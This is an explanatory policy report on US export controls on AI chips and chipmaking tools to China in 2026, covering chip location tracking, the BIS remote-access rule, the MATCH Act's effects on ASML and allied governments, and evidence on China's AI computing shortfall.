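An industry group that includes Nvidia had said that tracking chips was untested and possibly technically infeasible, according to Eastland. Chipmakers also worry about losing foreign customers. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain possible "backdoor" security risks in the H20, citing American lawmakers' calls for tracking. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors, and argued the next month that kill switches would help hackers and damage trust in American technology. The limits in the June text address much of that objection, though a foreign government might still dislike Washington keeping a record of the chips in its data centers.

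On November 30, 2026, Nvidia said it would require some cloud companies outside the United States to run Fleet Intelligence, its program for showing where chips are. The requirement applies to "neoclouds", companies whose main business is renting out AI chips. Eastland reported that US officials could use the results in audits. The requirement is hard to reconcile with the claim that tracking is infeasible, at least when the customer cooperates.

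The software may work less well against a customer who intends to smuggle the chips and can disconnect the servers first. Nvidia would then see that the chips had stopped reporting, perhaps after they had left the building. It could refuse to sell to that customer again, which is a serious threat to a company that depends on Nvidia but less so to a shell company set up for a single shipment. Nvidia can also drop its requirement at any time, and the requirement does not bind AMD. A federal rule would cover both companies and carry ECRA's penalties.

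### Why can renting a chip escape the rules?

Location checks cannot detect a violation if the chip never moves. An engineer in Beijing can send data to a server in Malaysia, train a model there and download the result. The chip's owner is Malaysian, and no hardware enters China.

Export controls apply to shipments and transfers of goods, software and technology, but renting out computing power is a service. BIS had long advised that its regulations did not cover this service because the provider was "not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user", as quoted in the law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

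In October 2023 BIS restricted shipments of advanced chips to third countries if the chips were "for an entity" headquartered in China. The rule did not specify whether a chip that a Malaysian company owned and rented to a Chinese one was "for" the Chinese company. Many companies assumed it was not, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of AI chips, partly to serve customers in China and probably partly because of smuggling.

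Large Chinese developers appear to have used this route. In a November 2026 letter to Commerce, Sen. Maria Cantwell (D-Wash.) cited reports that Alibaba and ByteDance had trained models on advanced Nvidia chips in foreign data centers, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*. A Malaysian data center due to open in 2027 with hundreds of millions of dollars of Nvidia's best servers is also expected to supply a Chinese technology giant, according to a *New York Times* investigation summarized in Hindustan Times' *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its ‘no sell’*.

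BIS now says that the 2023 wording already covered some of these rentals. In its view, a chip is "for" a Chinese company if that company is the only or main remote user of a data center, using more than half of its computing power. It has invited companies that broke this rule to report themselves. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls the agency's claims about past arrangements "contestable". The claims create difficulties for data center operators who relied on the agency's earlier advice.

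Nvidia seems to have used the same dividing line in early November 2026, when it told data center operators that 51 percent of their business must come from non-Chinese companies. Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access* notes that it is unclear how well this has worked. Even if every operator complied, Chinese customers could use 4,900 of the chips in a 10,000-chip data center.

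### The Remote Access Security Act

Rep. Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, sponsored a bill to settle whether BIS can regulate rentals. The bill would amend ECRA so that Commerce could control foreign adversaries' remote access to restricted items, including through cloud services, as it already controls shipments. The House passed it 369 to 22 on January 12, 2026. A day later, BIS issued the rule that opened the way for H200 sales.

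The bill would give Commerce a power without requiring the department to use it. Commerce would decide which chips and customers to cover, and a later administration could reverse those decisions. This may help explain the lopsided vote, since members could support the bill without setting a limit or overruling the president. The bill could still be costly for the industry. Nvidia said in July that the proposal could have "a material impact on our business", according to The Standard.

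Lawler's Remote Access Security Act was not among the three bills reportedly cleared for the defense bill, although the AI OVERWATCH Act has a clause on remote access. WilmerHale points out that BIS had urged Congress to pass Lawler's bill, apparently because it thought it needed the authority. BIS then acted in November 2026 without waiting for the Senate.

### What does the November 2026 rule cover?

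BIS released its interim rule on November 16, and the rule took effect three days later. In an unusual note, the agency said it was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. WilmerHale took this as a sign that the administration was divided over whether to issue the rule.

The main provision applies to data centers in any foreign country. A supplier needs a license to send them advanced chips if it knows that they provide, or will provide, more than 12 million in combined total processing performance (TPP) to companies based in Macau or in arms-embargoed countries such as China. A foreign subsidiary of a Chinese company counts as Chinese. The threshold is equivalent to:

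- Nvidia H200: 12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 chips
- Nvidia B200: 12,000,000 ÷ 36,000 ≈ 333 chips

That limit is a small share of a modern AI data center's computing power, and it is far stricter than Nvidia's 51 percent condition. BIS also combines the computing power of "linked" data centers that share work, so an operator cannot avoid the limit by splitting one large cluster between two buildings.

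The rule applies to chips already installed abroad. If a data center in Thailand bought H200s for Thai customers and later rented 1,000 of them to Tencent, BIS would treat the change of use as a new transfer and require a license. Data centers that already provided this much computing power to Chinese companies have until February 17, 2027, 90 days after November 19, to obtain one. American cloud companies' foreign data centers are not exempt from this provision.

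Suppliers must also find out who their customers' customers are. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), if a data center operator will not or cannot say who owns the companies renting its chips, the supplier must treat that as a warning sign and resolve it before shipping. The requirement applies even when an intermediary is involved, because the rule also covers indirect access.

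The rule requires data centers to apply for permission to rent chips to Chinese companies, but does not ban the rentals. Officials will review applications case by case, without a presumption of denial, which gives the administration another decision it could make strictly or loosely.

Data centers that serve only "commercial recommender systems", such as the software that chooses videos for a social media user, are exempt if the supplier reports the arrangement to BIS. The agency argues that this software does not pose the same security threat. The exemption could be valuable to ByteDance and Alibaba, whose main businesses depend on recommendations. The same chips can also train a language model, so BIS will need some way to check that they are used only for recommendations.

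A separate provision requires a license for any advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the final user is. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) describes these countries as having a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Buyers headquartered in the US are exempt if their suppliers file monthly reports. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), chips for the United Arab Emirates also need a license unless the deal involves only preapproved companies.

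### What does the rule leave open?

It is not entirely clear how to count TPP toward the 12 million threshold. If four unrelated Chinese companies each rent 300 H200s in the same data center, each uses about 4.7 million TPP, but together they use 19 million. WilmerHale's summary suggests that BIS adds the four companies' use together, while National Law Review describes access by "a company", which may mean that each company is counted separately. BIS is accepting comments until January 19, 2027, and Morrison Foerster expects the threshold to be a main subject of the comments.

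A Chinese company might also rent 700 H200s from each of ten unconnected data centers. None of the ten would reach the threshold, yet the company would have 7,000 chips. BIS wrote the rule mainly to hinder training, and the company would struggle to train one large model across these chips because training needs fast links between them. But it could easily use them to run finished models for millions of users.

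The rule does not define "remote access." It also does not define the "significant" computing power for which existing data centers must get a license, though BIS seems to mean anything above the threshold. The rule appears not to cover data centers inside the United States, because it regulates exports and transfers abroad. A Chinese company might therefore still rent restricted chips in a Virginia data center. Lawler's bill could cover such rentals, since it considers the user's location as well as the chip's destination.

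The largest uncertainty is whether BIS has the authority to do this. The agency relies on its power over goods and treats a new use of a chip as a transfer of the chip. An operator could object that the chip has not moved or changed hands, and that BIS is really regulating a service. The agency's earlier advice and its support for Lawler's bill help that argument. Because ECRA limits judicial review, a court may not consider the question until BIS tries to penalize a data center.

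Rep. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, welcomed the rule in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), saying it closed a loophole that China had exploited "for years". But BIS could reopen the loophole by amending the rule or granting licenses freely. The document that issued the rule also formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule, which the previous administration had issued less than two years earlier. The Remote Access Security Act would give the new rule a firmer legal basis, but would not stop a president from withdrawing the rule.

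## How would the MATCH Act reach foreign makers of chipmaking tools?

The MATCH Act would give American allies a few months to copy US limits on selling and servicing chipmaking machines in China. If they refused, the Commerce Department would apply American limits to those allies' companies. Sponsors introduced the bill in both chambers in April 2026. It is one of the three bills reportedly cleared for the annual defense bill, but it was not yet law as of December 4.

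The other two bills deal with chips that Chinese companies buy, smuggle or rent. China can also make its own chips, but it relies heavily on machines from ASML in the Netherlands, Tokyo Electron in Japan, and Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States. Chinese factories already make AI chips for Huawei, largely on foreign machines they have bought over the years. Rep. Brian Mast's statement, "Without these tools, China can't make their own chips," reported by the House Foreign Affairs Committee, is therefore a little too strong.

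### Where American and allied controls differ

A lithography machine projects a circuit pattern through a lens onto a silicon wafer, and other machines then add and remove thin layers of material. The finest patterns come from machines that use extreme ultraviolet light. Only the Dutch company ASML makes them, and its government has never let it ship one to China. Chinese chipmakers use the next best kind, deep ultraviolet immersion machines, which sharpen the image with a film of water between the lens and the wafer. The Chinese chipmaker SMIC has used these machines to produce Huawei's AI chips by exposing the same layer several times.

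The Netherlands already requires export licenses for certain immersion machines (Zhang, 2026, *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China’s Access To Chipmaking Tools*). The American rules go further in two ways. Since October 2022, American companies have needed a license to send almost anything to a Chinese factory that makes advanced chips, while the Dutch rules mostly list particular machines. ASML may therefore be free to sell an unlisted machine to a factory that Lam cannot supply. American citizens also need a license to service tools in such a factory, but Dutch engineers do not.

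BIS extended its controls to many foreign-made tools in December 2024 but exempted exports from more than 30 countries, including the Netherlands and Japan. Senator Pete Ricketts, the bill's lead Senate sponsor, calls these differences "servicing and entity-specific loopholes" in *Ricketts, Kim to Introduce MATCH Act* (2026).

### Which tools and factories does the bill cover?

The Senate version of the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (S. 4281, 2026) covers chipmaking tools that China, Russia, Iran and North Korea cannot make at comparable quality and in enough volume to meet 75 percent of their demand. If those countries needed 200 etching machines of some type a year and Chinese firms could supply 150 of comparable quality, the tool would not be covered under this test.

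Some tools are covered whatever the test shows:

- deep ultraviolet immersion lithography machines
- tools for making vertical connections through silicon, which chipmakers use to stack memory chips
- cryogenic etching machines, which cut deep, narrow holes at very low temperatures
- machines that deposit cobalt, a material for very fine wiring
- anything that already needs an American license for every destination in a country of concern

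Officials would deny licenses to send these tools anywhere in China except to existing foreign-owned factories, such as Samsung's plant in Xi'an.

Some Chinese companies would face a stricter rule and could receive almost no equipment. They are SMIC, the memory makers CXMT and YMTC, Huawei, Hua Hong, every Chinese toolmaker and any other Chinese owner of an advanced chip factory. The companies named in the bill would lose supplies even for plants that make only older kinds of chips. Including the toolmakers would make it harder for China to build its own machines from foreign parts.

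One clause may cover more companies than the sponsors intended. It adds any company that has a joint venture or research agreement with a listed firm, wherever that company's factories are. Under a literal reading, a French chipmaker that has a technology agreement with Hua Hong could lose access to Dutch tools for a plant in France.

Rep. Michael Baumgartner, the Washington Republican who sponsored H.R. 8170, narrowed the bill before his committee, House Foreign Affairs, voted on it. The US House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026) has no such clause and no longer names Huawei or Hua Hong. It limits the stricter rule for SMIC, CXMT and YMTC to facilities already under American restrictions on January 1, 2026. It also drops the countrywide limits on cryogenic etching machines, which Lam and Tokyo Electron make, according to *US Bill Targeting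 Chinese Chipmaking Scaled Back Under Pressure*. The committee approved the bill 36 to 8 on April 22, according to its *Foreign Affairs Markup Summary* (2026).

### How long would allies have?

The table compares S. 4281 with Baumgartner's substitute. The dates assume that the bill becomes law on December 20, 2026.

| | S. 4281 | House substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Officials identify tools and factories | 60 days | 90 days |
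| Officials tell Congress how talks are going | 90 days | 120 days |
| Deadline for allies | 150 days (May 19, 2027) | 240 days (August 17, 2027) |
| Deadline with the one permitted extension | 240 days (August 17, 2027) | 300 days (October 16, 2027) |
| Servicing at listed factories | License required and denied | License required |
| Expiry | None | Five years |

To extend the deadline, officials would have to certify that an ally is taking "concrete, verifiable steps" toward equivalent controls. Chinese companies may use the extra time to stockpile machines.

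Under S. 4281, the Commerce and State departments would then certify for each country either that it has adopted controls with the same practical effect as the American ones, or that it has not, that diplomacy has failed, and that more delay would materially undermine national security. Only the second certification would lead to American controls on that country's exports. An administration that wanted to avoid a fight with the Dutch could therefore sign neither. It would violate the law's deadline, but the bill would not impose the controls automatically.

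Baumgartner's substitute removes that way out. Commerce would have to extend the controls unless officials certified that *all* the supplier countries had matched them. But under another clause, nothing in the act directs officials to adopt unilateral controls that allies do not match in practice. The clause seems meant to protect American toolmakers from limits that don't apply to their foreign rivals, and a reluctant administration could cite it as a reason to wait.

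An ally could later end the American controls by adopting its own. If it then weakened them, Commerce would have to restore the American controls within 60 days of finding out. The House text counts lenient licensing as weakening, even if the rules themselves stay strict.

### How does a Dutch machine come under American law?

Suppose ASML assembles an immersion machine in Veldhoven and sells it to SMIC for a hypothetical $60 million. The lenses come from Zeiss in Germany and the light source from an ASML subsidiary in San Diego. S. 4281 would give BIS three grounds for claiming authority over the sale.

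The first is the machine's American parts. BIS normally controls a foreign-made product bound for China only if controlled American parts make up more than 25 percent of its value. If those parts are worth $9 million, or 15 percent of the machine's value, the rule doesn't cover the machine. The MATCH Act would lower the limit to zero, so the light source alone would bring the machine under American export controls.

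BIS could also use a foreign direct product rule, which applies whether or not a machine contains American parts. Such a rule covers a machine that is the "direct product" of American software or technology, such as one ASML built from an American design. It can also cover a machine made in a plant whose major equipment is itself the direct product of American technology. BIS used such a rule against Huawei in 2020, and TSMC stopped making chips for Huawei that September, although TSMC's factories were in Taiwan.

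The third ground is the widest. It would cover any machine containing a chip "presumptively" designed or made with American technology, software or equipment. Lithography machines contain many chips, and nearly every chip factory uses some American tools, so this ground would cover almost any modern chipmaking machine from any country. Officials would not have to trace where each chip came from.

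ASML would then need an American license as well as a Dutch one. Washington could stop a sale that the Dutch government had approved, though it would not be overruling Dutch law, as Omroep Brabant's *Wat is de Match Act en waarom maakt ASML zich zorgen* explains. ASML would have strong reasons to obey, because it needs American suppliers and customers and would face penalties under the Export Control Reform Act if it didn't.

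The bill would also let BIS act indirectly, by allowing the San Diego light source to go to Veldhoven only on condition that ASML not put it in a machine for China. That would be easier to defend against charges of overreach, since the light source is itself exported from the United States, but the effect on ASML would be much the same.

### From a servicing ban to a license

Lithography machines need regular maintenance, spare parts and software updates. S. 4281 defines servicing broadly enough to include remote troubleshooting, training and advice on good maintenance practice, and it would have required officials to deny licenses for all such servicing at listed Chinese factories. Machines already in China can keep running under a ban on new sales, but a servicing ban would gradually make them less reliable. The Next Web expected the servicing ban to affect every advanced and near-advanced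 chip factory in the country.

Negotiators softened this part of the bill late. Eastland reported on December 4 that companies such as ASML would need American permission to service restricted tools but would not face an outright ban. The final text was not yet public. The change resembles Baumgartner's April substitute, which required a license for servicing but did not require officials to deny applications.

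The change's effect depends on the Commerce Department, which could refuse every application, as under the original ban, or approve them all and leave ASML's Chinese service business almost untouched. Lawmakers had set out to limit the department's discretion over sales to China, but this change restores some of it.

### What would the bill cost ASML?

China accounted for 29.1 percent of ASML's net sales in 2025, and the company expects about 20 percent in 2026, according to Zhang. Its dependence on China was therefore falling before the bill could have any effect. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimates that up to $9 billion in sales is at risk. This upper limit was published before the report that servicing could continue under license. ASML could probably also keep selling older types of machines to Chinese factories not on the list.

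Germany and Japan also have a stake. ASML's German suppliers Zeiss and Trumpf might come under the rules, according to UA.News' *Премьер Нидерландов назвал законопроект США о чипах крайне неосторожным*. Tokyo Electron benefited when the House shortened the list of tools, but S. 4281 would still cover its cryogenic etching machines. Japan's Nikon is the only major maker of immersion lithography machines besides ASML.

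Roger Dassen, ASML's finance chief, argues that the restrictions would lead China to develop competing machines sooner. The sponsors' test partly allows for this by leaving out tools that China can already make well. But S. 4281 applies the test as of the day the bill becomes law, and it covers immersion machines whatever the result. If a Chinese company began mass-producing good immersion machines in 2030, ASML would still be shut out of the market unless Congress changed the law. The House version would have expired by the end of 2031.

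### Why do allies object?

The Dutch government mainly objects to another country deciding its export controls. A foreign ministry spokesperson told Politico that each country is responsible for its own export controls and that extraterritorial measures are "unacceptable between partners", as quoted in Freedom Bunker's *America’s China Chip Crackdown Pits US Security Hawks Against Dutch Tech Giant* (2026). Dutch ministers had made two trips to Washington about the bill by late June, according to NL Times' *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions* (2026).

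The sponsors can point out that S. 4281 puts diplomacy first. Its opening section calls an agreement with allies, helped by "positive incentives", the "best and most sustainable path". The Dutch may see this as less generous, since the talks would have a deadline and the United States would have decided in advance what they must accept.

Dutch trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma told parliament in June that the government shared its partners' security concerns but preferred to judge each license application individually. But S. 4281 requires a general policy of denial or something with the same practical effect. The Dutch could keep case-by-case review and still satisfy the bill only if they refused nearly every application.

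The European Union's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said on November 30 that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed", and that European controls work and "there is no leakage". *US bid to extend China tech curbs comes at allies’ expense*, in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quotes him at length. If he meant illegal diversion, his remark did not address the sponsors' main concern, which is sales and repairs that European law allows. Baumgartner said the United States could not leave "open back doors" for China to acquire the tools, according to MeriTalk. Sponsors also say the bill is fair to American toolmakers, who lose business when a foreign competitor can supply a factory that American companies cannot.

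European politicians also complain about unfairness. Bart Groothuis, a Dutch lawmaker, said it made no sense for Washington to block European machines while letting American companies sell AI chips to China. The AI OVERWATCH Act would only partly address his objection, because Commerce could still license the H200. A better reply is that a chip adds only its own computing power, while a lithography machine can help produce chips for many years. That is a reason to control machines more strictly, but it does not explain why Washington should decide for the Netherlands.

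ASML could also face conflicting laws. Beijing issued regulations in April that let it fine foreign companies for carrying out foreign laws it considers overreaching. French trade minister Nicolas Forissier said all of the EU's instruments "remain available" in response to the bill. Those include a statute that forbids European companies to comply with foreign laws on an official list.

The Dutch have some leverage, because American chipmakers cannot produce advanced chips without ASML's machines. On December 4, Prime Minister Rob Jetten said his cabinet had written to Congress, following an earlier letter from the Dutch parliament. He would not say whether the Netherlands might use ASML's position to pressure Washington, but he ruled nothing out, according to Omroep Brabant's *Ook kabinet stuurt Amerikanen brandbrief over beperkingen ASML*. Withholding the machines would hurt American chipmakers,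 but ASML would also lose some of the customers it would need most if it lost the Chinese market.

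## Would tighter limits slow China's AI or strengthen its chip industry?

ASML argues that cutting off Chinese customers will push China to develop its own machines. People who want to sell AI chips to China make much the same argument about Huawei.

Supporters of tighter limits argue that Chinese developers are short of computing power, that China cannot make enough chips to end the shortage, and that some imported chips would end up serving its military. If all three claims are true, withholding chips slows Chinese AI, including military AI.

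Supporters of selling American chips to China argue that limits guarantee Huawei a home market without its strongest competitor, that American chipmakers need Chinese revenue to pay for research, and that China's dependence on American chips gives Washington leverage. They think limits may slow China for a few years but will leave it with a stronger chip industry.

Both sides could be right about different periods. The evidence from 2025 and 2026 favors the supporters of limits for the period until about 2028, but is much less clear about the 2030s.

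### Are Chinese developers short of computing power?

Several Chinese AI developers say the chip shortage is holding them back. Khawam reports that at a summit in January 2026, Alibaba's top AI scientist put the chance that the world's leading AI company will be Chinese within five years at no more than 20 percent, mainly because of the shortage. Another Chinese scientist said the gap with the United States might be widening. FDD Action's *S. 4456, AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026) quotes Lin Junyang, one of Alibaba's AI leads, saying that American computing power may be "one to two orders of magnitude larger than ours", or 10 to 100 times as large. The two Alibaba statements may come from the same person. Developers who are behind have an obvious reason to blame their chips, so these statements are weak evidence on their own.

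Chinese companies' orders are better evidence that they lack enough good chips. By January 2026 they had ordered more than 2 million H200s, worth over $54 billion, according to Reuters' *US Approves Nvidia H200 GPU Sales to China with Conditions* (2026). Buyers who expect rationing often ask for more than they need, but few would offer that much for an older chip if they had enough good ones.

Chinese developers have also had trouble replacing Nvidia's chips with Huawei's. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but could not complete a training run, even after Huawei sent engineers to help. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia, according to the research group Epoch AI, which blames Huawei's immature software as well as its hardware.

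### Why are Chinese models so close behind?

Chinese models are not far behind American ones, although they should be if chips matter so much. Chinese companies publish the weights of many of their best models, so outsiders can test them. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) looked up when a closed model had first matched each open one on a general index of ability. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose score Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days when Kimi's weights came out in November, and it grows by a day every day until a better open model appears.

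Other measures give longer gaps:

- Epoch AI found an average of four months on its own general index between January and May 2026.
- The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, found four to seven months in cybersecurity, down from six to ten through most of 2025.
- *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, found four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, which developers cannot train their models to pass.

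The gap is therefore probably wider than the headline figure, but it is still small given how much the two countries' chip supplies differ. Chinese models can also do difficult practical work. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that China's GLM 5.3 had turned published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the fixes. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, was surprised that the best closed models had not pulled further ahead, according to 4o4-ai's summary of his views. This is the best evidence for people who doubt that chip limits do much.

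There are at least four explanations, and they have different implications for policy. Chinese engineers may have learned to do more with fewer chips, in which case limits will matter less over time. They may also be training their models on the outputs of American ones, a form of copying called distillation. In *On Kimi K3*, a July 2026 commentary, Thezvi judged that Moonshot, the Chinese company behind Kimi, had distilled Claude but that copying was "nothing close to the whole story". Chip limits would not stop distillation, though a company that relies on it will find it easier to follow its competitors than to overtake them.

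The other two explanations are that Chinese companies trained the models on chips they bought before the limits tightened, or on chips they rented abroad or obtained from smugglers. If they used chips bought earlier, the gap could widen as those chips wear out and become outdated. If they relied on rented and smuggled chips, the controls have had little effect because of loopholes, and closing them could make the controls much more effective.

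Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind, almost twice as far as Kimi, even though Amazon can buy any chip it wants. So access to chips is not the only thing that determines how good a model is. But a test score measures only a company's best model. A company also needs chips to run experiments and serve customers, and it could match an American score three months later while still being short of chips for both.

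Nobody can know how good Chinese models would be today if Nvidia had been free to sell China its best chips since 2022. They might be just as far behind, or they might be ahead, so the current gap does not show whether the controls work.

### How many AI chips can China make?

Epoch AI's median estimate is that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025, while Nvidia will make 5.9 million. Huawei's chips are also much weaker. Its 2026 output would have the processing performance of 880,000 Nvidia H100s, less than 4 percent of the 23 million H100s that Nvidia's output would equal. At the extremes of Epoch AI's ranges, that share would be at most 6 percent.

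AI chips normally need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked memory chips placed beside the processor to feed it data quickly. The researchers worked out how much HBM Huawei could get from each source, then how many AI chips that would support.

| Huawei chip | Source of memory | Chips in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower, non-stacked memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Korean HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 430,000 |
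| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

Only 16 percent of these chips use Chinese-made HBM. Chinese companies stockpiled about 13 million foreign HBM stacks before US controls on it took effect, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its share in 2026. With Chinese HBM alone, Huawei's output would stay around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. The smuggling figures are largely guesswork, because the researchers inferred them from jumps in two distributors' revenue.

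The Council on Foreign Relations, a New York think tank, reached a similar result in December 2025 from more generous assumptions. Its *China's AI Chip Deficit* assumes that Huawei will make 2 million chips in 2026 and 4 million in 2027, but still estimates that Huawei will produce only 4 percent of Nvidia's computing power in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027.

Memory seems to limit China's AI chip production more than factory space does. SemiAnalysis forecast that SMIC would have ample capacity by the end of 2025. But a smaller share of SMIC's chips work than of TSMC's, and an Ascend chip takes about eight months to go from blank wafer to finished product, compared with three for similar chips at TSMC, according to Tom's Hardware.

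Huawei's newest chips are about half as fast as Nvidia's H100, which went on sale in 2022. Nvidia's current B300 is nearly seven times as fast as Huawei's best chip at very low precision, and Epoch AI expects the ratio to reach about 17.5 in 2027. Huawei does better on memory bandwidth, where its 950DT is close to the H100. It compensates for its slower chips by linking up to 8,192 of them in a single system, whereas Nvidia links 72 in a rack. Data moves more slowly between distant chips in a system that large, and Huawei has not published figures showing how well the system performs.

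These estimates support the claim that China cannot match American production this decade, but they don't show that it will remain short of chips in absolute terms. In Epoch AI's optimistic scenario, Chinese memory makers expand their HBM capacity 18-fold, and Huawei makes the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s in 2030. That is 12 to 18 percent of Epoch AI's estimate of Nvidia's production in 2028, but more than half of what Nvidia will make in 2026.

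Nearly all of Huawei's production problems come from controls on chipmaking machines and memory. A ban on selling H200s would not cause any of them, but it would stop Chinese companies from making up the shortfall with imports.

### Where does the 900,000 figure come from?

The estimate that the January 2026 rule would let China buy nearly 900,000 H200-equivalent chips, about twice what it could make that year, is the work of Janet Egan and James Sanders. They published their calculation in CNAS's *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security:

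- H200s that Nvidia had sold worldwide: about 2,000,000
- AMD's MI325Xs, converted to H200s: 97,000
- Share sold to American users, at 85 percent: about 1,782,000
- Half of that, the most the rule allows: about 891,000

The number of H200s Nvidia had sold affects the cap most, and it is partly a judgment. Egan and Sanders started with an Epoch AI estimate that Nvidia had sold 4.3 million H100s and H200s combined. They assumed that 2 million were H200s because Nvidia did not start delivering that chip until the second quarter of 2024. The cap would fall to about 680,000 if the true number was 1.5 million, or rise to 1.1 million if it was 2.5 million.

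The 85 percent comes from estimates of where the world's AI supercomputers are, excluding those in China. In CFR's *The New AI Chip Export Policy to China*, Chris McGuire, the former US official, put the cap at 1 million H200s, with possibly another million H100s. He assumed that Americans had bought about 2 million H200s and perhaps 2 million H100s. Egan and Sanders left out the H100 because they expected officials to license only chips subject to the 25 percent tariff. Their total rises to 2.3 million if they include every chip the rule allows.

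The claim that this was twice Chinese production is less secure. Egan and Sanders averaged two forecasts that were far apart. SemiAnalysis expected 300,000 of Huawei's 910Cs in 2026, while Bloomberg reported plans for 600,000 910Cs and 100,000 of a stronger chip. Their average of 390,000 H200-equivalents implies that they counted a 910C as about three-quarters of an H200. The H100 and H200 have the same TPP, so Epoch AI's later estimate fits on the same scale:

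| Estimate of Chinese output in 2026 | H200-equivalents | A cap of 890,000 as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis forecast | about 227,000 | 3.9 |
| Bloomberg forecast | about 553,000 | 1.6 |
| CNAS average | 390,000 | 2.3 |
| Epoch AI, Huawei only | 880,000 | 1.0 |

The main reason for the higher estimate is the Ascend 950PR. SemiAnalysis assumed that Huawei's output depended on HBM, but Huawei designed this chip to work without it. By Epoch AI's figures, the chip adds the equivalent of about 380,000 H100s. Sales data also suggest that the early forecasts were too low. The research firm IDC found that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026 (Baptista and Pan, *Nvidias China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds*). IDC's count may include weaker models.

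By the newer estimate, the cap is about equal to Huawei's yearly output and smaller than China's total output, because other Chinese companies also make AI chips. McGuire wrote that 1 million H200s would add 250 percent to the computing power China could install in 2026 from its own chips, but with Huawei's output at 880,000, they would add about 114 percent.

If Nvidia and AMD delivered all of the nearly 880,000 chips that Commerce had approved by May, Chinese companies would still gain about as much computing power as from everything Huawei makes in a year. An H200 also has three times the memory bandwidth of a 950PR, which helps it run finished models.

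### Would the chips reach China's military?

Some of the chips sold to Chinese companies would probably reach the Chinese military, at least indirectly. CNAS cites research by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology on companies that had won more than one AI contract from the Chinese military. Nearly three-quarters were civilian firms that reported no state ownership. Chinese law also requires companies to help the military and security services. If Alibaba rented H200s to an army laboratory over its cloud, American officials would have little chance of finding out.

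Whether China's military needs these chips is much less clear. A contract with a civilian company does not show which chips that company uses for military work. (American AI companies do military work too, and CNAS mentions Pentagon contracts worth $800 million with xAI, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.) China's military could also get chips from Huawei. An order for 15,000 chips would take only 1 percent of Huawei's 2026 production, and commanders might prefer chips that Washington cannot cut off or tamper with.

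A stronger version of the argument is that if H200s help Alibaba train a better model, China's army can run that model on Huawei chips, whatever the conditions on who may use the H200s. McGuire concludes that the United States should deny China all AI chips. But this version assumes that imported chips improve Chinese AI in general, so it adds little for someone who doubts that chips are the main constraint.

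### Do limits hand Huawei a home market?

Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on November 12, 2026, and repeated this argument under oath on December 1, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*. The Associated Press story *Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China* (2026) quotes him as saying that Nvidia had about 95 percent of the Chinese market before the controls and that its Chinese competitors have since become "giants".

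According to IDC, Nvidia's shipments in China fell 44 percent from a year earlier to 678,000 in the first half of 2026, or 34 percent of the market. Huawei's rose from just over 300,000 to 572,000, or 28 percent of the market. Nine of the 11 Chinese chipmakers that IDC tracks also shipped more than the year before.

IDC did not identify the models of the 678,000 Nvidia chips it counted or say whether they included smuggled Blackwells. Commerce said in July that very few H200s had reached China, and Huang had said that Nvidia's share there had "dropped to zero". Nvidia's legal share could therefore be much lower than 34 percent.

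American limits only partly explain Huawei's growth, because Beijing has also been steering companies toward Chinese chips. Supporters of selling chips to China reply that Beijing pushed harder because Washington had shown it could cut off supplies. They have a point, but China set national targets for making its own chips in 2015, seven years before the first American limits on AI chips. Wei Shaojun, vice chairman of the China Semiconductor Industry Association, said in January 2026 that China would keep pursuing its own technology even with Nvidia chips available. "The purpose of importing is to catch up better," he told state media, as quoted by Khawam.

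Protection from American competition also helps Huawei less when it cannot make enough chips to meet demand. Chinese companies applied for 3.4 million American chips, and Huawei expects to ship about 1.5 million of its own. In a shortage that large, most imported H200s would go to customers Huawei could not supply anyway, so China would gain computing power and Huawei would lose few sales.

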